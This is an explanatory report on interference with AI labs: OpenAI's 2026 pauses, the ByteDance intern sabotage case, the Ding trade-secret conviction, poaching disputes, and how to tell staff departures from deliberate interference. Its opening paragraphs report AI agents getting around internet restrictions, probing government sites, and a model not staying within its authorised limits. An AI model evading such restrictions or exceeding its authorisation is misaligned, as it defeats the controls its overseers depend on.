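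OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

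OpenAI also shelved a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This case is unusual in having a planned date, a missed release and a stated cause, which was the model's behaviour. How much this delayed the frontier depends on how good GPT-6.1 Astra was and how soon a competitor could match it. OpenAI has published no score for the model.

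## Proven and alleged interference with AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause their own training in 2026. In a few other cases, someone else stopped or damaged an AI company's work, or is accused of doing so. The evidence ranges from confessions and court judgments to rumours on social media, sometimes within a single case. Nobody in these cases has given slowing AI as a motive, and no court has found that it was one.

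### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had been an intern there for three years. The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called these figures "seriously exaggerated". The company said the intern had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

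In a disciplinary notice to staff that November, ByteDance said Tian had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company reported him to two industry bodies and his university, and decided to sue because he kept denying the tampering. Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* that a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh note that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek this much money.

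The size of ByteDance's claim is good evidence against the rumours. The company asked for about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline of Rogelberg's article, and a company suing for damages has every reason to count all its losses. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim was in line with direct losses, including wasted computing power.

In early December, while ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian was pending, the NeurIPS conference gave a best-paper award to research on image generation with Tian as the first of five authors. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* notes that the paper came from Peking University and ByteDance's commercial technology department, where Tian had worked.

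The court has since ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) (roughly "dismissed ByteDance intern's start-up valued at $200 million, as the two sides disagree about the tampering"). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. Press reports say Tian also forfeited all his wages. He says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the reports may be counting one penalty twice.

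That October, Tian admitted on a podcast that he had interfered with a colleague's experiments. People who had worked on the affected projects then circulated a long reply. ByteDance, Tian and these colleagues disagree about how much he interfered.

| | ByteDance, in 2024 | Tian, in 2026 | The colleagues, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | About four months |
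| What it affected | A research project, but no official projects | One intern's experiments | LlamaGen, a small research project, and Goku, a much larger video-generation project |
| What it cost | 8 million yuan | Colleagues' time, for which he says he apologised | Months of troubleshooting, including by staff from outside the team |

The court's finding of a breach doesn't settle which version is right. Three of the colleagues signed the reply by name, and 凤凰网 found from their public profiles that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. They know the project well, but they also lost months of work and want investors to be wary of Tian. He is raising money, so he has an obvious reason to play down the damage. In 2024, ByteDance wanted to reassure its customers, which may be why it described the project as minor. The colleagues say the company had put more and more of its chips into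 Goku. If they are right, ByteDance's description was misleading.

The colleagues also accuse Tian of passing off an existing open model as one his own team had trained. They say the team later had to redo the training. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网 published them. If the accusation about the model is true, Tian delayed ByteDance by misreporting results as well as by sabotage.

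Tian has given two explanations for his actions. He told Bloomberg that he shut down another intern's work to free computing power for other researchers, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* (roughly "dismissed for serious misconduct, former ByteDance intern sets up a lab and raises $30 million"). On the podcast he said he had never been short of chips himself and had acted because the other intern was stopping colleagues' programs and managers did nothing. The two explanations are compatible and fairly close to ByteDance's. In all three, Tian was angry about how his own team worked and wasn't trying to help a competitor.

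The computing cost was small by the standards of a frontier lab. By Denain and Wu's estimate, OpenAI spent $1.1 million on research computing about every two hours in 2024. The researchers' lost time probably mattered more. The colleagues say they spent May to July looking for ordinary faults, and even when training recovered they couldn't be sure they had fixed anything. A team in that position also has to wonder which of its earlier results it can trust.

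Even so, four months of disruption may have delayed Goku by less than four months, since some of the work went ahead. It probably did not delay the frontier at all, because Chinese language models already trailed the American ones by months and Tian did not delay Goku's competitors in video generation.

Despite the affair, Tian now runs a company, yet to be named, that is developing world models, which simulate how the physical world behaves. The company has no product, but investors have put in about $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. Its ten staff include other former ByteDance employees.

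### A conviction for deleting a company's data

In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of data at a Beijing technology company, including training material that its AI games department had collected over several years and models the department had developed. The department stopped its research projects to recover what it could. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and a higher court dismissed his appeal. Prosecutors describe it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) (roughly "AI engineer turned insider wipes 89 terabytes of his company's game data").

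Wang said he thought nobody needed the data any more. Prosecutors found that he had secretly agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's computers, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. By their account, he damaged the work deliberately but did not aim to weaken the company, so the case narrowly fails to meet the definition of sabotage used here. His employer was also not a frontier lab.

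Wang had no quarrel with his employer, yet he received a far harsher penalty than Tian. Courts base penalties on the damage done and the law broken, so a long sentence is poor evidence that the offender meant to slow the company down.

### Copying from Google

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took confidential information from the company without stopping any of its work. He copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

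While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, but not those for theft, because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Earlier accounts of the verdict, including the Justice Department's, describe a theft on behalf of China, an allegation the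 judge has since rejected.

Chhabria described the theft in very different ways. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

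Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the American government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google stood to lose its advantage over other companies. Reuters notes that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less reliant on Nvidia. If Zhisuan had built a working supercomputer from the designs, a Chinese competitor would have caught up a little without slowing Google down.

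Theft can still slow a lab indirectly. A lab that no longer trusts its staff may restrict who can read what, and researchers then spend more time asking for access or repeating each other's experiments. These precautions would cause the same delay even if nothing had been stolen.

To turn the pages into a computer, Ding would also have needed a factory to make the chips, a great deal of money and people who knew how to fix problems. The Justice Department describes his pitches to investors but no finished machine.

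### Meta's hiring drive

Hiring a competitor's researchers is harder to classify than copying its files, because the competitor loses the researchers but still has the files. The competitor sometimes also alleges theft, as xAI did in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025 is the hardest case. That June, Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and approached some of them himself.

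Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that they had received such bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of people in senior roles had received very large offers, and that these weren't simply signing bonuses. The $100 million figure comes from a rival of Meta and is a poor guide to what most recruits got.

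By the end of June, at least eight OpenAI researchers had agreed to leave for Meta. In a memo to staff that Wired published, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to a burglary and promised to revisit staff pay. A few days later, Altman told employees that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people. Chen's reaction suggests that the departures hurt OpenAI more than Altman admitted, though a company may also raise pay to prevent further departures.

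Meta seems to have wanted these people for their work. It made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, chief scientist of the new division. When it cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups that October, it spared the unit where many of the new recruits worked. It would have had little reason to protect that unit if it had only wanted to keep researchers away from OpenAI. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, and in August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

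This is strong evidence against predatory hiring, since the main legal question is whether the employer wanted to use people's work or only to deny it to a competitor. It doesn't rule out a mixed motive, or show that every recruit had useful work to do. At least two people who left OpenAI for Meta returned within weeks.

The drive had no clear effect on OpenAI's progress. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year after the researchers left and was still on the company's long-term trend, though extra spending on chips and salaries may have hidden some of the damage.

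Meta stayed close behind OpenAI and may have narrowed the gap. In May 2026 its best model was about four months behind OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the recruits helped Meta get that close, the recruiting drive made AI as a whole less dependent on any one lab, whatever its effect on OpenAI.

### Governments that keep researchers in or drive them away

A government can also stop a foreign lab from hiring someone. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so they are weaker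 evidence than a published rule would be.

Such limits protect Chinese labs from poaching and leaks. They damage nothing in the United States, unlike the attacks that MAIM's proponents expect, though they may keep American labs from hiring people who would have sped up their work. They could also slow the Chinese labs, because researchers who can't travel learn less from foreign colleagues, and talented people may avoid an employer that keeps their passports.

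In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally recruiting Taiwanese engineers. It had searched 34 locations and questioned 90 people. It alleged that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had used a company registered in Samoa to set up a business in Taiwan and hire staff there. The investigation does not prove that the companies broke the law, and a company may hide its recruiting simply because the law forbids it, without wanting to harm the engineers' former employers.

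Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If it lost enough of these experienced engineers to reduce its output, every lab that depends on those chips would have to wait. But there is no sign that this has happened, and the engineers' new employers would eventually make more chips with their help.

The United States makes it harder for foreign researchers to come or stay, mainly for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, saying it would protect American workers. A frontier lab that pays a researcher millions of dollars can easily afford the fee, but a university or small start-up may not. The fee is therefore more likely to reduce the supply of future researchers than to remove the labs' current ones.

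Other immigration decisions can affect a lab directly. In April 2025, US authorities denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the country for 12 years. A colleague said she had been important in building GPT-4.5. She planned to keep working for OpenAI remotely from Vancouver.

OpenAI would lose more if someone in her position joined a foreign competitor. China introduced a new visa for young science and technology graduates in October 2025, within weeks of the American fee. If the United States turns away a researcher and she joins a Chinese lab that is months behind, she may help it catch up. But the frontier will advance more slowly without her unless that lab takes the lead or an American one finds someone as good.

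## How to tell ordinary departures from deliberate interference

The ByteDance intern confessed, but confessions are rare in such cases. Outsiders usually know only that several researchers left a lab within a few weeks and that some joined the same competitor. Whether these departures are suspicious depends on how many researchers would have left anyway.

### How many people leave in a normal year

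The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers. SignalFire (2025) found that the share of employees still at the company two years after joining was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. By comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, though that figure includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than new ones.

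The retention figures are also getting old. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026. More than four-fifths of its current staff therefore joined too late to be included.

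Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. For each person who left in 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in spring 2023, but about two in summer 2026.

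The ratio isn't an attrition rate, because it can fall when exits rise or when hiring slows. But we can combine it with Zeki's estimates of annual growth, which are about 97% for this part of OpenAI's staff and 152% for Anthropic's. If OpenAI gains a net 4.7 people for each one who leaves, growth of 97% implies that a year's exits equal about 21% of the staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives 7% for Anthropic. Both results are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but OpenAI's is close to what SignalFire's data imply.

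A one-sided flow of staff to a competitor is also poor evidence of a raid, since leavers tend to go to the same few places. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. SignalFire expected some of this, since Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

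The number of departures can look alarming when the period they cover is left out. According to Nolan, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, have left the company. The paper came out in July 2021, so the team lost about 11% of its members a year, which is close to DeepMind's normal rate in SignalFire's data.

### How often chance produces a cluster

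Consider a research group of 100 people that loses 20 a year and replaces them. This is Meta's rate in SignalFire's data and slightly more than OpenAI's. The group should lose five people in an average quarter. If each person's decision has nothing to do with anyone else's, the number of exits follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. The chance of exactly k exits in a quarter is

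P(k) = 5^k × e^(−5) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Adding up the chances of zero to seven exits gives about 87%, so the group loses eight or more people in about 13% of quarters, or roughly once every two years.

Ten such labs have 40 quarters a year between them, so even without interference they should produce about five clusters of eight or more exits every year. About once a year, one of them should lose at least ten people in a quarter. An observer who counts any three-month period, instead of only calendar quarters, will find even more clusters.

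How surprising a cluster of departures is depends on how often people normally leave. If a group of 100 loses only ten people a year, it has eight or more exits in 0.4% of quarters, and ten labs with such a group would together see one such quarter about every six years. Eight exits in a quarter from a group of that size would therefore be much more surprising at Anthropic than at Meta, where people leave at a higher rate.

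In practice, researchers don't decide independently whether to leave. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, told Nolan that more researchers than usual were leaving DeepMind to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". When John Jumper moved to Anthropic, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. People who work well together have good reason to stay together, and the first to leave can tell the others what the new employer is like.

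If the group still loses 20 people a year but they always leave in pairs, an average of 2.5 pairs leave each quarter, and four pairs make a cluster of eight. Clusters of eight or more then happen in about 24% of quarters instead of 13%, so ten labs would produce nearly ten a year. Leaving in pairs raises the chance of very large clusters proportionally more. Twelve or more people leave in about one quarter in 24, compared with one in 180 when people leave independently.

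A shared grievance, such as a reorganisation or an unpopular rule, can also make a dozen people leave at once, even if they aren't friends and haven't spoken to each other. Current and former DeepMind staff described low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in competitors that had not yet gone public. They also mentioned aggressive recruiting by Meta and Microsoft. DeepMind had made it harder to publish research in 2025, and some researchers who had joined to do open-ended science ended up building products for Google.

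### How much a cluster should raise suspicion

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can help estimate how likely it is that a cluster of departures involved interference. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rival interferes with a lab in 100 of every 10,000 quarters. Clusters occur in 50% of the quarters with interference and 25% of those without. If a cluster occurs in a quarter with interference, investigators have a 30% chance of finding a message in which the rival's recruiter tells someone to steal files or damage an experiment. If it occurs in a quarter without interference, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something they mistake for such a message.

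| What investigators know | Quarters with interference | Quarters without | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| There was a cluster | 50 | 2,475 | 2% |
| There was a cluster, and they found a message | 15 | about 2.5 | 86% |
| There was a cluster, and they found no message | 35 | about 2,472.5 | 1.4% |

The cluster raises the chance of interference by only one percentage point, because clusters are twice as common with interference as without it. The message is 300 times as common with interference as without it. Investigators who find no message still can't rule out interference, since in this example most interference leaves no message.

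Two people who agree on every fact about the departures can still disagree about whether to worry if they started with different beliefs about how often rivals interfere. Someone who thinks rivals interfere in 10% of quarters would, after seeing the cluster, put the chance at 18% for this quarter.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI took this problem to court in 2025. It could point to a cluster of departures, some alleged downloads and an OpenAI recruiter who had spoken to two of the leavers, but it had no instruction from OpenAI to take anything. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) recounts that eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. In August xAI sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li. In September it sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged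 them to steal trade secrets.

The list of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company suing OpenAI will list the people who went to OpenAI and has no reason to mention others who left that summer for Meta or a start-up.

xAI's allegations against the eight also varied greatly. It accused Li of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another engineer of copying files that included a recording of a meeting where Elon Musk discussed the company's plans. Two people admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. Someone else tried to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, but failed. xAI didn't accuse two others of taking anything.

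Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support the claim. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She thought xAI might have a claim against a couple of its former employees. Two former employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they allegedly copied files, but she found no sign that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to copy the files.

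Her reasoning is consistent with the probabilities. Someone who is about to change jobs talks to a recruiter, and someone who wants to keep files from the old job copies them in the same few weeks, so the two events coincide whether or not the recruiter asked for the files. Someone might use an encrypted app to hide an illegal request or to keep a job search from their current boss. These facts would be about as likely with or without a request for the files, so they barely help to determine whether the recruiter made one.

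xAI argued that it couldn't know what OpenAI had told the recruits until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. Lin didn't accept this. In March she also refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The revised complaint relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted secrets about xAI's Grok 4 model. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that, in her view, xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI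 Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also warned that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about past projects, as interviewers routinely do.

An early court victory weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI obtained an order barring Li from working at OpenAI until it had confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Because Li never started there, xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he had taken. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate case against him was still active in June.

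xAI might have got further outside California. Many American courts accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, under which a former employer can argue that someone in a similar new job is bound to use its secrets. California's courts reject the doctrine because it would work like a non-compete agreement, Tishler writes. The freedom that helps know-how spread in Silicon Valley thus makes it harder for a company to prove that a rival stole from it.

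Lin's rulings suggest that a judge will infer little from timing and recruiting. They don't establish that OpenAI did nothing wrong, because she never tested the facts at a trial. Even if xAI had won, it would have proved theft, not that OpenAI was trying to slow it down. OpenAI's lawyers offered an ordinary explanation for the departures, that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent" anyway. That explanation helped their client, but by June all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left.

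### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

A company can also interfere with a rival by hiring people it doesn't need. American antitrust law forbids such predatory hiring in some circumstances. The leading case is *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges believed it was the first reported case of its kind.

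MacNeal-Schwendler and Universal Analytics both sold versions of NASTRAN, an engineering program first developed at NASA. MacNeal-Schwendler had about 90% of the market and Universal Analytics about 5%. In 1986 and 1987, MacNeal-Schwendler hired five of Universal Analytics' six key technical employees. They were hard to replace because training in the field took two years.

To win its monopolisation suit, Universal Analytics had to prove that MacNeal-Schwendler held monopoly power, had deliberately gained or kept it by unlawful means, and had harmed Universal Analytics by doing so. The judges assumed that MacNeal-Schwendler had such power and that losing the five people had made Universal Analytics less able to compete, which left them to decide whether the hiring was unlawful.

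To identify predatory hiring, the judges adopted a test from the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner. A plaintiff can show either that the employer hired people to keep them from a competitor and not to use them, or that it clearly did not use them. The judges also mentioned a third possible proof, that the employer meant to pay the people it hired more than it could reasonably expect to earn from their work.

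The judges decided that hurting Universal Analytics was at most a secondary motive, even though the company had a memo that looked like excellent evidence. In it, a MacNeal-Schwendler executive recommended hiring one of the five, wrote "we wound UAI again" and asked for the memo to be thrown away. But the executive also mentioned a colleague's strong endorsement of the candidate and noted that MacNeal-Schwendler could fire him if he didn't work out.

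The other facts also favoured MacNeal-Schwendler. The programmers had approached it, mostly through employment agencies, and all but one had been unhappy at Universal Analytics. They got raises of no more than 20%, started work in their own specialities at once and were free to go back. The judges concluded that no reasonable jury could find the hiring unlawful, so the case never went to trial.

A company can therefore hire most of a small rival's technical team, knowing and welcoming the harm this will do, and still act legally as long as it wants the people's work. This rule sensibly protects workers, who would otherwise find it harder to leave a struggling company. But it also makes the law a poor way to detect hostile motives, because most employers will find some use for people they have paid for, even if they hired them mainly to hurt a rival. Areeda and Turner also thought that courts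 shouldn't try to judge whether the employer used its new hires well.

It would be harder to prove that an AI lab hired researchers to keep them from rivals. No lab has close to 90% of the market for AI models, so a plaintiff might lose before the court considered anyone's motives. Overpayment would be almost impossible to prove, because a researcher who made OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 go 1% further would be worth $500 million. The tactic is also expensive in California, where a lab can't stop an idle recruit from leaving.

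Employers can also gain legal protection by hiring staff for fixed terms. Littler's *California and Ninth Circuit Competitors Beware*, a law firm's commentary, notes that companies are generally free to recruit a competitor's staff when those people can quit at any time. If they have fixed-term contracts, their employer can more easily sue the recruiter for inducing them to break those contracts. The employer wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted to slow it down, so a win would reveal little about the recruiter's motives.

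### Courts and counterintelligence officers

A civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Counterintelligence officers, who protect a country or company from foreign spying and sabotage, often have to act on much less evidence. American security clearance guidelines tell officials to resolve doubts in favour of national security, so people can lose access to secrets without proof of wrongdoing. Most AI researchers don't need a clearance, but their employers can also act on suspicion, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026 when it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

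The two standards differ partly because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose that missing a case of interference is C times as bad as acting against an innocent person. Acting is then justified once the probability of interference exceeds 1 / (1 + C). If both errors are equally bad, C is 1 and the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court. If missing a case is 20 times as bad, the threshold is just under 5%. The cluster in the invented example gave a 2% chance of interference, which is too low to justify action even at that threshold. The same cluster would justify action for an officer who initially thought that interference occurred in 10% of quarters.

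C also depends on the action. Checking who opened a file does almost no harm to an innocent person, so even a weak suspicion can justify it. Firing someone as a spy can end their career. If officers used a single threshold for both, they would be either too slow to check or too quick to accuse.

Officers can point out that a competent saboteur won't leave written evidence for a court. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for nearly a year, and ByteDance's researchers say they spent months looking for ordinary faults before they identified the tampering. Anyone who waits for proof that would satisfy a court may get it only after the damage is done. A foreign intelligence service is also likely to hide its work better than an intern would, so finding no evidence is less reassuring when a state might be involved.

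The opposing argument is that most people flagged on weak evidence are innocent. In a hypothetical example, two of a lab's 2,000 researchers work secretly for a foreign government. A security check that flags 90% of such agents and only 2% of everyone else will flag about 42 people, 40 of them innocent. If the check gives weight to family abroad, foreign degrees or trips home, most of those 40 will be foreign-born, because innocent immigrants share these traits with agents. The problem arises whenever agents are rare.

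These mistakes have hurt American science before. In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage. In 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over allegedly undisclosed links to China. They dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in 2022, after critics accused it of treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

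Qian Xuesen's case did more lasting harm. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but American officials suspected him of communism and took away his security clearance in 1950. They never proved that he had spied. After five years under restrictions, he left for China, where he led missile development.

A frontier lab that treats foreign-born staff as suspects could repeat this on a smaller scale. Some of them would leave, perhaps for a competitor abroad, and some candidates would turn down its job offers. Those losses would slow the lab's work, even though there might never have been any sabotage to prevent. An undetected saboteur can also set work back by months, but the lab can limit that damage without knowing whom to suspect, for example by keeping separate copies of important work and requiring two people to approve a change. It makes sense to apply these precautions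 to everybody and make accusations only when there is direct evidence.

### Evidence that would settle it

Evidence can distinguish ordinary departures from deliberate interference only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. The number and timing of departures rarely meet this standard, but some other facts could.

| What to look at | Ordinary departures | Deliberate interference |
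|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's messages | Pay, the work and a starting date | Requests for files, or a plan to hire whoever the lab can least replace |
| The recruits' new jobs | Real work in their own field | Little or nothing to do |
| Exits from similar labs | A similar rise, or a clear local cause such as a new boss | A rise at one lab with no such cause |
| Records of access to code and data | Normal use until the last day | Unexplained changes or deletions, or copying at someone's request |
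| Payments | Salary and shares from the new employer | Hidden payments, especially from someone else |

A recruiter's instruction is the most useful of these kinds of evidence because it connects the departures to someone's intention. It indicates interference only if it is an instruction to harm the lab or take something from it. A plan to hire the people who are hardest to replace is ambiguous, since they are usually also the most valuable to a new employer. The recruits' later jobs can help resolve the ambiguity, but only after several months.

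Comparing labs can rule out some innocent explanations, such as causes that affect the whole industry. If every lab loses more people after a competitor goes public, no separate cause is needed to explain one lab's losses. But an unexplained rise at one lab is weak evidence of interference, because it may have an ordinary cause that outsiders haven't heard about, such as an unpopular manager.

A company that suspects theft can also look for its secrets in a competitor's products. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how the design software company Autodesk pointed to bugs in a rival's program that were identical to its own. Identical bugs are evidence of copying because programmers working independently rarely make the same mistakes, even though they may well build the same features.

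In a 2019 case, an expert for the self-driving car company WeRide said that a competitor, AllRide, couldn't have developed its driving abilities independently in the ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. AllRide had also placed its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide, one that suited WeRide's code. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a trial.

Fast progress would be less convincing evidence against an AI lab, because new models appear every few months and a sudden improvement may come from more chips or a technique that several labs discovered independently. It's also hard to trace any one ability of a model back to a particular file. Even if a company proved that a rival used its secrets, it would still need other evidence that the rival wanted to slow it down.

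Sabotage can leave clearer evidence, because the lab owns the damaged system. The lab can compare the code that ran with an earlier copy, see which account made each change and repeat the experiment on a machine the suspect never used. If the fault disappears there and returns when the lab puts the altered code back, the code caused it. The lab then has to find out whether someone made the change by mistake, which is easier if the same person kept making similar changes and hid them.

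Recruiters' messages are much harder to get because the company under suspicion holds them and has the strongest reason to delete them. MacNeal-Schwendler's memo survived even though its author had asked the chief executive to throw it out. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case before discovery, so OpenAI never had to produce its recruiter's messages.
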